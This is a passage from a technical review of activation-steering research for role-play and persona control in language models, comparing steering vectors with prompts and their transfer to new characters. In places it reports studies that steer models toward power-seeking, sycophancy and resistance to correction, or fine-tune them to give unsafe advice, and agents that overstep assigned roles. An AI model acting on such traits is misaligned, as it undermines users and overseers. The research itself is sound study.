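*Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) builds each role vector by combining the most relevant sparse autoencoder features that role prompts activate, and the vector's strength can be adjusted. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues point out that the study used only two roles, one of them a mathematics teacher, and scored correct answers to arithmetic and commonsense questions rather than how well the model played the role. On that measure, steering beat the role prompt in most settings, but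 two roles are too few to show that the method carries over to others.

To test the knowledge account directly, a researcher could steer a model towards Curie, with and without a short biography in the prompt, and score its manner and factual accuracy separately. If Bas and Novak are right, the vector should produce her manner and the biography should correct the factual errors. The developer's nurse would then need medical knowledge in the prompt, even if steering reproduced her temperament well.

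### Steering compared with a prompt

A prompt can specify any new character and needs no extraction or calibration. A nurse vector is therefore worth the effort only if it works better than a nurse prompt or improves results when combined with one.

On Qwen at a temperature of 1.0, the occupational vectors alone worked almost as well overall as the role prompts. Steered answers succeeded 2.6 percentage points less often than prompted ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was much larger on questions from the role's own field, where 80.0% of prompted answers succeeded but only 55.6% of steered ones did. The overall figures are close because five sixths of the questions come from other fields. At lower temperatures the prompts were clearly better overall, and on Llama they were better by about 20 points at every temperature tested.

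Part of the own-field gap may come from the wording of the prompts, which spell out how each role reasons about its own subject. The vector might do better in comparison with a one-line prompt. The researchers raise this possibility but didn't test it.

Steering compares better with prompting when the target is a trait rather than a character. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) changed models' altruism, attitudes to risk and two kinds of creativity, using either probe directions or features from sparse autoencoders. Both methods often beat basic prompts, although the advantage depended on how the researchers wrote the prompt. This matches Bas and Novak's finding that vectors do about as well as prompts for personality traits and much worse for characters.

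The developer wanted to strengthen roles the model already plays, so the most relevant test for her combines a role prompt with the role's vector. At about half the usual strength, this combination beat the prompt alone by 5.0 to 7.8 points in all five settings where the text stayed coherent enough. On Qwen, a judge choosing among the six roles identified the right one in 49.8% of these answers, compared with 37.8% for the prompt alone. The gain came entirely from questions outside the role's field, where a model prompted to play a lawyer, for example, tends not to sound distinctly like one.

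Combining the vector with a prompt raised the share of Qwen's answers that fell below the coherence threshold from 3.1% to 9.8%. No steering strength met the coherence requirement on Qwen at a temperature of 1.5 or on Llama at 1.0, so the researchers couldn't combine vector and prompt in those two settings.

The advantage also faded in long conversations. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran 18 conversations with Qwen under each condition, three per role and each 30 turns long, and scored every answer from 0 to 3 for how well it fit the role.

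| Condition on Qwen | Turns 1–5 | Turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 |
| Vector | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| Prompt and vector | 2.62 | 2.21 |

With both the prompt and the vector, the model started well ahead of the prompt alone but ended level with it. Adding a constant vector at every token evidently doesn't keep the model in role, which is surprising if one thinks of drift as the role's activation fading. The vector alone held up slightly better. Over the last five turns it succeeded 13.3 percentage points more often than the prompt, but the researchers picked that window after seeing their first results and treat the lead as only suggestive. On Llama, the vector alone stayed behind the prompt throughout.

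A nurse vector might therefore make the nurse more recognisable in her first few answers, but there is little evidence that it would stop her from drifting out of character half an hour later.

### Settings that adjust while the model writes

Several methods from late 2026 adjust the steering as the model writes its answer, which could reduce the tuning needed for each character. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, apply this to teams of agents that build software. Each agent has a job, such as chief executive, programmer or code reviewer, but agents often do each other's work. For example, a reviewer that should only comment on a program may rewrite it.

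For each role, they compute a vector from the activations at the end of the prompt, with and without the role instruction. They also train a detector, a linear probe that estimates the probability p that the agent is overstepping its role. The role instruction stays in the prompt, and at every token the method adds the vector in proportion to that probability:

h' = h + αp · v_role

When α is 1, the method multiplies the vector by the detector's probability before adding it, so it adds a tenth of the vector when the probability is 0.1. In one example, the probability began to rise before the reviewer had written any code, so the steering could act before the mistake appeared.

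On 1,200 software tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, the number of agent outputs that overstepped a role fell from 987 to 132. The programs also scored 11% higher for quality, and the teams finished in less time. On a second system running Llama 3.1 8B, oversteps fell from 423 to 114. The researchers had built the vectors and detectors for these same roles, using a different set of tasks.

The same layer and the same α worked for every role on a given model, unlike in Song and colleagues' results. Yang and colleagues report that different roles had similar effective ranges and show this for two, the chief executive and the chief product officer. The detector isn't the main reason the shared settings worked. When they switched it off and steered at a fixed strength, the number of oversteps on the Qwen system fell even further, to 93, although program quality dropped slightly and some answers became nonsense.

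The two studies probably got different results because their roles and aims differed. Jobs in one software company resemble each other far more than 275 mixed roles, and Yang and colleagues wanted agents to stick to a job the prompt had already given them, not to become someone else. Their totals also combine all the roles, so a role that got worse could go unnoticed. A developer whose characters are as similar as these jobs may be able to share settings across them, but each new role would still need its own detector, trained on examples of overstepping.

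*SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the layer instead of the strength. Its "personas" are traits such as power-seeking and sycophancy, and it steers towards several at once. At each token, the method measures the cosine between each layer's activation and each trait's vector, averages it over the last 32 tokens, and subtracts that trait's usual value at that layer. It then subtracts the average for the other traits and steers each trait at the layer where the difference is largest.

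In one example on Llama, power-seeking and resistance to correction stood out at different layers, and those layers changed as the answer went on. But the measure compares traits with each other, so with only two traits, the layer where one stands out most is always the layer where the other stands out least. The example therefore doesn't show that either trait would need a different layer if steered alone, and Zeng and colleagues' finding that one layer suits nearly all traits could still be right.

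The steering results are better evidence. Across two models and two ways of building the vectors, the method had a stronger effect than both fixed-layer methods in 21 of 28 comparisons, and in 15 of those its lead over both was statistically significant. But with one kind of vector on Mistral, it barely affected sycophancy, while a fixed-layer method clearly increased it. Wicaksana and colleagues tested no characters, so their work shows only that choosing layers during generation can help when vectors compete. The developer steers one character at a time and may not have that problem.

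*One Model, Many Minds* (2026) adapts the vector itself to the question. It learns a set of N latent roles, each stored as a vector e_n, and a network that decides how much of each to use for a question Q:

v_Q = Σ w_n(Q) e_n

The weights w_n depend on the question, so a medical question and a legal one can get different mixtures of latent roles without anyone choosing a role. But the latent roles need not correspond to recognisable characters, and the question is the only input that selects them, so the developer would have no direct way to select a specific role such as a nurse.

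## Producing vectors for characters with no examples

To extract a nurse vector, the developer has to make the model answer as a nurse many times and then filter the answers. With thousands of characters to support, she would rather generate each vector from a written description or combine trait vectors she already has. Researchers have tried both methods, though mostly on targets that aren't characters.

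### From a description to a vector

The hypernetwork that Sun and colleagues trained to produce vectors is a language model. It starts as a copy of the Gemma-2 model it will steer, with some of the later layers removed.

1. It reads a description, such as "references to legal terminology".
2. At each of its layers, it also reads the activations that the steered model computes for the user's prompt.
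3. A small network converts its final activation at the description's last token into a steering vector.
4. The steered model adds this vector at layer 20 and writes its answer.

The hypernetwork is trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit each description, not on correct vectors. Training adjusts the hypernetwork's weights so that the vector it produces makes Gemma more likely to give those answers, while Gemma's weights stay fixed. Sun and colleagues used about 16,000 descriptions with 72 user prompts for each, or more than a million examples.

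They tested the result on 500 descriptions from the training set and 500 new ones. A judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for following the user's prompt, fitting the description, and fluency. The table shows the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any one of them is low.

| Method | Gemma 2B, trained | Gemma 2B, new | Gemma 9B, trained | Gemma 9B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
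| Prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Hypernetwork, full version | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Hypernetwork, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |

The full version did as well as a prompt on descriptions it had been trained on, but on new ones it scored 20% lower than a prompt with the small model and 14% lower with the large one. The prompt did about equally well on both sets, so the new descriptions weren't harder in themselves.

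The hypernetwork compares better with mean-difference vectors, the usual method for roles. Even without reading the user's prompt, it scored about twice as high on new descriptions as mean-difference vectors did on descriptions they were built for. So for concepts, a predicted vector can be at least as good as an extracted one. But the full version, which reads the prompt, produces a different vector for every prompt, so it wouldn't give the developer one nurse vector to store and reuse. The description-only version would, but it scored about a third lower than the full version.

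The descriptions are labels for sparse autoencoder features. Sun and colleagues don't count how many of the 16,000 describe characters, and none of the ten they list does. Those ten include time references, Java interfaces, mathematical notation and employment contracts. A vector for legal terminology should make the model mention the law, which is much easier than making it reason and talk like a lawyer.

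A generator trained only on characters would also have far less data. The hypernetwork's score on new descriptions rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the training descriptions. It overtook the best earlier steering method, which learns a separate vector for each description, only when trained on all 16,000. The largest set of roles in the steering experiments so far has 275, and the character collection of Zai and colleagues has about 2,100.

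Sun and colleagues also did not compare a predicted vector with the one for the most similar training description. A new description may have a near-duplicate among the 16,000 used in training. The hypernetwork could then score well by reusing what it had learned for the duplicate, which wouldn't help with a character unlike any in the training data.

### Later generators

Two methods from 2026 also take a description and work on concepts absent from training, but neither produces an ordinary steering vector. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) trains a network that takes the description and an activation's current position and outputs the direction in which to move that activation. It uses the same kind of test concepts as Sun and colleagues and leaves combinations of several concepts to future work.

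Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, trained one set of small changes to the weights of the model's attention, the part of each layer that draws on earlier tokens. The changes are the same for every concept, so the model must get each concept's description from its input. This amounts to training the model to follow such descriptions better. On concepts absent from training, the method beat prompting on all six models, scoring 1.52 to prompting's 1.24 on Gemma-2-9B, for example.

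Of the tests Jafari and colleagues ran, the closest to a test on characters used the Big Five personality traits. Their method scored between 4.92 and 4.98 out of 5 and prompting scored between 4.92 and 4.95, with each ahead on three models. Prompting was already close to the maximum, so this test could hardly have shown an advantage for their method. It also covered five well-known traits rather than new characters.

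A predicted vector should also be compared with putting the same description in the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including Sun and colleagues' hypernetwork and the network from *Beyond Steering Vector*, on two Gemma-2 models. No activation steering method expressed the target more strongly than a prompt written by a language model without also causing more side effects, such as less fluent text or worse performance on other tasks.

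### Testing on new people

An older study has a much better test design for this purpose, although it doesn't edit activations. Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, used survey answers from 18,339 people on 1,476 multiple-choice questions. They converted each answer to a number between 0 and 1 and looked for 16 numbers u for each person and 16 numbers q for each question such that

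⟨u_i, q_j⟩ ≈ r_ij

where r_ij is person i's answer to question j. People with similar opinions end up with similar u. A small network then turns u into a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors that the model reads ahead of the question as if they were text.

The researchers tested the model on people they had kept out of all training, including that of the soft-prompt network. For each person, they held the question numbers fixed, worked out u from a few of the person's answers, and had the model predict the rest.

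On GPT-J-6B, accuracy was 41.4% with one answer per person, 49.3% with five, and 58.8% with 100, not far below the 61.8% for people in the training set. Prompting the model with a person's demographics gave 32.1%, and prompting it with five of their answers to related questions gave 39.3%. On Falcon-7B, the method scored 39.1% with one answer per person, barely above the 38.2% for the demographic prompt. Both are old models that were poor at using information in a prompt, so the method's advantage over prompting would probably be smaller today.

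Li and colleagues also ran a comparison close to the one missing from Sun and colleagues' work. They sorted people in the training set into six groups and replaced each person's u with the group's average. Accuracy with GPT-J fell only from 61.8% to 55.8%. For new people, the method needed about 20 answers to reach 55.1%, so with fewer answers it may do no better than picking the right one of six ready-made personas.

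Someone could apply this design to steering by training a generator on some characters and testing its vectors on others. But predicting survey answers is easier to score than playing a nurse, and it doesn't test how a person talks.

### Adding traits together

The developer could avoid training a generator by describing the nurse as a mixture of traits and adding up their vectors:

v_nurse = Σ w_i v_i

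Here v_i is the vector for one trait and w_i is how much of that trait she wants. If the traits are independent, each weight controls one trait, so she can choose the weights directly from the character's profile.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, extracted ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, one for each end of each Big Five trait. In one test, they added the "inventive" and "nervous" vectors, each with a weight of 1. A judge rated the answers from 0 to 100 for inventiveness, nervousness and carelessness.

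| Vector added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The sum of the inventive and nervous vectors had almost exactly the combined effects of the two, including their side effects. The inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 and the nervous one by 7.7, and their sum raised it by 8.4. An unwanted effect is less of a problem if the developer can predict it and correct for it.

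The correction can be large, though. Feng and colleagues describe their vectors as approximately orthogonal (nearly at right angles), but the cosine between "calm" and "dependable" is 0.751. Suppose the developer wants a calm, dependable nurse and adds these two vectors, each with length 1 and weight 1. The sum's inner product with the calm vector is 1 + 0.751, so the push towards calm is 75% stronger than she intended. Lowering both weights to 0.57 brings both pushes back to the intended strength.

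Now suppose she wants a character who is calmer but no more dependable than before. The sum should have an inner product of 1 with the calm vector and 0 with the dependable vector, which takes weights of about 2.29 on calm and −1.72 on dependable. The resulting vector is 42% longer than the nurse's, so it disturbs the activations more. If behaviour at least roughly follows these inner products, characters whose traits don't usually occur together will be harder to build than stereotypical ones.

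### Traits that move together

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) found much larger side effects. They steered two models up and down along each Big Five trait and compared the answers on a scale of 1 to 5. On Llama-3-8B, steering for openness changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by 3.5 in the opposite direction. After they made the five vectors exactly orthogonal, neuroticism still moved by 3.0 points and openness by 2.9, and the answers became less fluent.

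This seems to contradict the table above, where the inventive vector, which represents high openness, left nervousness almost unchanged. Differences between the tests may explain this. The unsteered model in the table was barely nervous, so steering it towards openness could hardly make it less nervous. Bhandari and colleagues also steered away from openness, which could raise neuroticism, and they steered strongly enough to cover most of the scale. A developer who tests only gentle steering in one direction could therefore miss large side effects.

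Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) report in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that simply adding several personality vectors fails because they interfere with each other. Their method makes the vectors orthogonal as it combines them. Bhandari and colleagues' results suggest this may not be enough, because traits that occur together in the training text can stay linked in the later layers even when their vectors don't overlap.

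A sum may also miss something that belongs only to the combination. To measure this, Zai and colleagues extracted vectors for pairs of Jungian functions directly, using characters who scored high or low on the two combined. They then looked for the weights that brought the sum of the two single-function vectors closest to the joint one:

u_12 = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + r

Here r is the remainder that no choice of weights can remove. The joint vector has length 1, so r would have length 0 if the parts explained that vector fully and length 1 if they explained none of it.

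| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair's own functions | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated functions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

These are averages over twelve pairs. On Llama, a remainder of 0.38 leaves about 14% of the joint vector's squared length unexplained (0.38² ≈ 0.14). Unrelated functions explain about 40% of it, so much of the fit comes from something all the functions share. Some characters may also have been in the groups used to compute both the joint vector and the single ones, which would make the vectors more similar.

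The fit varied a good deal between pairs. It was worst on every model for introverted sensing with extroverted intuition, where the remainder was 0.60 to 0.68. Zai and colleagues didn't steer with the fitted sums, so nobody knows whether the remainder matters for behaviour. They steered with one of the directly extracted joint vectors, which raised both scores on Llama, but extracting that vector required characters who already had the combination.

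### From traits to a new character

These composition results all concern traits or new combinations of known traits, and the steered model was not playing a character. Feng and colleagues also tested new characters, writing 100 eight-turn conversations for personas such as a family doctor and a food truck owner. Before each reply, the model read the persona's profile and the situation and chose a weight between −2 and 2 for each Big Five trait. The researchers then added the weighted sum of the trait vectors while the model wrote its reply.

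A judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. None of the trait vectors came from these personas, so this is fairly good evidence that existing vectors can improve how a model plays a new character. Feng and colleagues compared several settings on the same 800 turns, but most alternatives were only one to three points worse, so tuning can't explain much of the result.

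However, the characters came from written profiles, and the vectors only adjusted their moods, for example by making the food truck owner sound overwhelmed. The steered model also had an extra step to think about how the persona should react. A fairer comparison would give the unsteered model the conclusions from that step in words.

This approach may work less well for the developer's nurse than for an overwhelmed cook. The developer would presumably want the nurse to be compassionate, dependable and calm, but the unsteered Qwen model already scored between 90.8 and 96.1 out of 100 on all three. Adding the vectors with a weight of 1 raised compassion by 5.1 points and the other two by at most 0.5, so a nurse made of these traits would be hard to tell from the default Assistant. Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern on Qwen3-8B, where steering raised hyperbolic and impolite behaviour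 by about 40 points but did not raise respect or dependability. They also found that the result of combining two traits depended on whether the model already showed each of them.

Explicit personality cues in a prompt can also override steering vectors, as they consistently did in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025). This doesn't always happen, since Tang and colleagues' vectors did change how models played 26 characters, but the vectors may have little effect if the profile describes the nurse's temperament.

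Traits alone also don't specify her job, so a doctor with the same personality would get the same vector. Real people would be even harder to steer towards, since Bas and Novak had trouble steering towards public figures even with vectors extracted for each of them.

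## Steering on new prompts, tasks and traits

Few studies keep a vector fixed and change the character, but several change the wording of the prompt, the task or the trait. These provide only indirect evidence about new characters. A new character brings a new prompt, and usually new subject matter and default behaviour. If steering is unreliable when only one of these changes, it is unlikely to be more reliable when they all change together. This inference is plausible but not certain, so it needs checking against the studies that do change the character.

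### Averages that hide reversals

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at what steering did to each question. They built vectors for 40 behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, both old models by now. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour, and they measured

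m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

where y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y₋ is the other one, and a logit is the model's raw score for an answer before it computes probabilities. They steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to m. The slope of that line is the "steerability". A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

Steerability varied widely, both between behaviours and between questions about the same behaviour. For several behaviours, almost half the questions had a negative slope. An average can hide this. If the slope is +3 on half the questions and −1 on the rest, the mean is +1 and the vector looks moderately effective.

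Some of the variation came from the answer format. The researchers had balanced their examples so that the wanted answer was A as often as B, but some behaviours were still easier to steer when it was A, and others when it was B. Balancing the examples therefore doesn't make a vector work equally well in both cases. Similarly, a developer who collects the same number of answers from a pirate, a lawyer and a ghost can't assume that the resulting vector will work equally well for all three.

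Tan and colleagues then changed the prompt in four tests. In two, they extracted the vector with the ordinary prompt and applied it after a user instruction to show more or less of the behaviour. In the other two, they extracted the vector under a system instruction to show more or less of the behaviour, and applied it under a user instruction to do the opposite. The rank correlation between steerability on the old and new prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen.

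Behaviours that steer well under one prompt tend to steer well under another, but the rank correlation behind this finding only compares orderings. It would have been 1 even if every slope had halved under the new prompts, which would have made every coefficient too low. The effects were weaker there on average, particularly on Qwen.

Vectors also transferred better between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. The relation was weak, with rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer. It could still be a problem for steering characters, since a pirate and a nurse, for example, presumably behave quite differently without steering.

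### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

Braun looked for warning signs in the activations themselves, using 36 sets of questions of the same kind on Llama 2 7B. Each vector came from 250 questions, and 500 others tested it. One measure is how well the training questions agree on a direction:

agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(d_i, v)

Here d_i is the difference in activations between the two answers to question i, and the steering vector v is the average of those differences. A value near 1 means the differences all point in nearly the same direction.

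The other measure is how cleanly the two kinds of answer separate along the vector:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean positions of the two groups and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 2. With standard deviations of 4, it falls to 0.5 and the groups overlap heavily.

Behaviours with better agreement and cleaner separation steered more reliably. Braun concludes that vectors fail when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. These measures may not be as informative for roles, since Bas and Novak found no link between separation and steering success across their 50 targets. The test questions also came from the same sets as the training questions, so the measures predict reliability on familiar kinds of questions, not transfer to new ones.

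The developer could still compute agreement across characters instead of questions, provided she leaves each character out of the average she compares it with. In the earlier example, there are three characters, and the part of each vector unique to its character is twice as long as the shared part. A character's vector then has a cosine of about 0.68 with an average that includes it, but only about 0.26 with the average of the other two. When agreement is computed across 250 questions, leaving one out makes almost no difference.

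### From short questions to emails and summaries

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* changes the task instead of the instructions. The researchers built 36 vectors for writing preferences, such as bullet points, rhyme and the style of old radio broadcasts, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They derived the vectors from answers to short general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. For each vector, they searched two layers and a range of coefficients, and kept the setting that produced the strongest expression of the preference with coherence of at least 75 out of 100.

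Even on the short questions, some preferences hardly showed up or came with incoherent text. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, formal tone and informal tone were among the ten most steerable preferences on both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the ten least steerable. The researchers suggest that steering works best for styles that affect the whole text and are already common in the model's writing. Pirate speech affects the whole text but is far from the model's usual style, so we can't predict from this pattern how steerable a pirate would be.

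They then used the same vectors and settings on 125 summaries and 100 emails from PLUME, a benchmark for personalized writing. Many preferences came through less strongly, and more of them deteriorated badly in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and section headers transferred poorly on both models. Tweet style, however, became much stronger, perhaps because summaries are already short.

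Some of the losses may have causes other than the task. One judge scored the short questions from 0 to 100, while a different judge scored the emails and summaries from −2 to 2. The researchers had also chosen each setting by its score on only five short questions, so some settings probably scored well by chance and would have done worse on any new material. A developer who compares a nurse with the development characters can avoid the difference in scoring by using the same judge and scale throughout.

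The study also combined vectors for pairs of preferences. Single preferences in those pairs scored about 76 on Qwen and 72 on Llama. The table gives the average score for the two preferences together, again on the short questions.

| How the two vectors were combined | Qwen, preferences | Qwen, coherence | Llama, preferences | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then added | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
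| Each at a different layer | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points, and only the equal-length averages kept the text coherent on both models. Most methods scored zero or below on the emails and summaries when applied to four preferences at once.

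Arithmetic explains part of this for the equal-length averages. The average of four perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length ½ and pushes a quarter as hard along each of them as that vector would alone. The researchers kept the coefficient fixed as they added vectors, so each preference got weaker while the text became more coherent. Someone who adds a vector for compassion to one for staying in role will face the same trade-off, even if each works well on its own.

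### Role vectors used for something else

Role vectors can also affect behaviour they were not built to change. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) made two models less sycophantic using vectors for a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge from the library of Lu and colleagues. For comparison, they built a targeted vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

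In each of the 300 questions, the user states a philosophical opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. Each test run used 150 of these questions, most of which had not been used to choose the coefficients. The table shows how steering changed the log-odds of the agreeing answer and the percentage of questions on which the model agreed with the user.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B, log-odds | Gemma 2 27B, points | Qwen 3 32B, log-odds | Qwen 3 32B, points |
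|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, mean of ten | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

The three role vectors averaged 68% of the targeted vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen when measured by log-odds, but about 103% on Gemma and 62% on Qwen when measured by the percentage of agreeing answers. The two measures can differ because a vector can make a sycophantic answer much less likely without changing which answer the model prefers. The judge vector evidently did this on Qwen, where it moved the log-odds by 1.70 but the agreement rate by only 4.4 points.

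The comparison with random vectors also weakens the Qwen result. On average, random vectors moved Qwen's log-odds 39% as far as the role vectors did, and their effects varied so much that the effects of the three role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random mean. On Gemma, they were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond it. So the Gemma result, though smaller, is better evidence that the content of the roles matters.

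Gemma became less sycophantic when the researchers steered it towards two other roles, the scientist and the contrarian, while Qwen became less sycophantic when they steered it away from those roles. The effect did not always rise or fall steadily with the steering coefficient, so steering Qwen towards a scientist does not necessarily make it more sycophantic. But a developer who had chosen the coefficient's sign using Gemma would have started with the wrong sign on Qwen.

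Kelkar and colleagues left both roles out of their headline averages. Including them, each with the sign that suited the model, lowers the averages to about 59% and 92%, so leaving them out inflated the result only slightly.

A role's name did not reliably predict its effect. Steering Gemma towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator did not consistently make it more sycophantic. Similarity between vectors was no better a predictor. Gemma's judge vector was closer to its peacekeeper vector than to its skeptic or devil's advocate vectors, yet steering towards the judge clearly reduced sycophancy, while steering towards the peacekeeper barely affected it.

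This is good evidence that a direction built for one purpose can serve another, at least on Gemma. It doesn't show that the steering strengths transfer, because the researchers tuned them on sycophancy questions from the same set. The models also weren't playing a character during the test. For the developer, the main lesson is probably that a vector meant to keep a pirate in role may also change how readily the pirate agrees with the user, a side effect she won't notice unless she measures it.

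### A straight line under fine-tuning

Steering would need far fewer tests if behaviour in a familiar setting reliably predicted behaviour in a new one. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found such a relation for fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights instead of its activations. They trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about cooking, DIY and other subjects. They ran similar experiments with sycophancy. They call these two dispositions "personas", though neither is a character.

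The two rates follow a curve when plotted directly but roughly a straight line after a probit transform:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here p_trained is the rate of unsafe answers on the subject used in training, p_new is the rate on another subject, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Φ⁻¹ turns a rate of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. It gives differences near 0% and 100% more weight than equal differences near 50%.

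If a is −0.5 and b is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject 50% of the time. For a model that gives unsafe medical advice 98% of the time, the rate on the other subject would be about 70%.

For medicine and DIY, a single line explained 97% of the variance across all five models and many training settings. Changing the learning rate or the regularization mostly moved models along the line. The line's slope depended on which layers were trained. It was 0.63 when only the first three were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were.

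The line also predicted results for models it wasn't fitted to, though less well. When the researchers fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. (An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.) In the worst case, R² was −6.81. This tested the line on new models, but with a pair of subjects the researchers had already measured. A similar line for pirates and nurses would need data on nurses before it could make predictions.

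Steering gave much noisier slopes. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it only for unsafe advice and only on Qwen2.5-14B. They extracted a vector at each layer from a version of the model trained to give bad medical advice, and added it to the ordinary model at seven strengths. Steering at middle layers produced the most unsafe answers. Steering at many early and late layers produced few unsafe answers at any strength, so the points for those layers lay close together.

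The slope of a line is hard to estimate from points that are close together. If the rate on the first subject ranges only from 1% to 3%, its probit values span 0.45, compared with 3.29 for a range of 5% to 95%. With the same scatter around the line, the slope's standard error would be about seven times as large. A rate of 2% measured on 256 medical prompts also has a standard error of almost 1 percentage point, so chance could explain much of the apparent movement between 1% and 3%.

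The noisy slopes therefore show that this experiment couldn't measure steering's transfer well at most layers, not that steering transfers less predictably than fine-tuning does.

### Tuning on two traits and testing on three others

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, used a design close to the one the developer needs, but with traits instead of characters. They chose their method's general settings on two traits, apathetic and humorous, then tested it on three others: evil, sycophantic and hallucinating.

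Their method starts from an observation about prompts. When a prompt tells a model to be sycophantic, it changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

h' = h + α · max(0, ⟨w, h⟩ + b) · v

The weights w and the constant b set how strongly to steer at each token, and α is still the overall coefficient. In the version below, training adjusts v, w and b so that the steered activations match those a successful prompt produces.

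The table shows how strongly the answers expressed the three test traits, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the steered text was as coherent as prompted text.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vector of constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
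| Varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength made a large difference when the method steered at one layer, but little when it steered at every layer. The all-layer version with varying strength beat prompting on all three models, though only slightly on the two Llama models. Neither of the tuning traits was among the test traits, so this is good evidence that the method works on traits it wasn't tuned on.

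The study doesn't show that a vector or a coefficient transfers. Each test trait got its own vector, trained on up to 1,000 examples of that trait. On two of the three models, the single-layer methods used layers that earlier work had found best for these traits. The researchers also searched for a coefficient that brought the text to the required coherence. Because the search didn't use trait scores, it shouldn't have inflated them much, but a nurse persona would need its own search.

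In a second experiment, Heyman and Vandeputte skipped the search and fixed α at 1 for 12 kinds of formatting instruction, such as writing without commas. Four models followed the instructions 55% to 66% of the time when steered with a single-layer version with varying strength, trained to reproduce successful answers rather than activations. They did so 11% to 19% of the time with a constant vector trained in the same way, 7% to 12% without steering, and 62% to 86% with a prompt.

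Training had already set a suitable strength for each instruction, so one value of α could work for all of them. If the same held for characters, the developer would still need nurse answers to train a nurse vector, but she could skip the search for a coefficient.

### How well the analogy holds

Gilg and colleagues' preference probes provide a rough check of the analogy. Their correlation with the model's preferences barely fell on a topic left out of training, but roughly halved on another character. At least for reading preferences, a new character was much harder than a new topic, as the analogy predicts.

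Steering fits the analogy less well. The Assistant's probe still controlled most choices under all six personas, even though the persona prompts changed the model's preferences far more than an extra instruction would. Steering can also have a stronger effect in a new setting, as the tweet vector did on PLUME.

Much of the unreliability that Tan and colleagues found was already present before they changed the prompt. So if a vector fails on a new character and the developer reruns it on the original one, she should check individual answers as well as the average.

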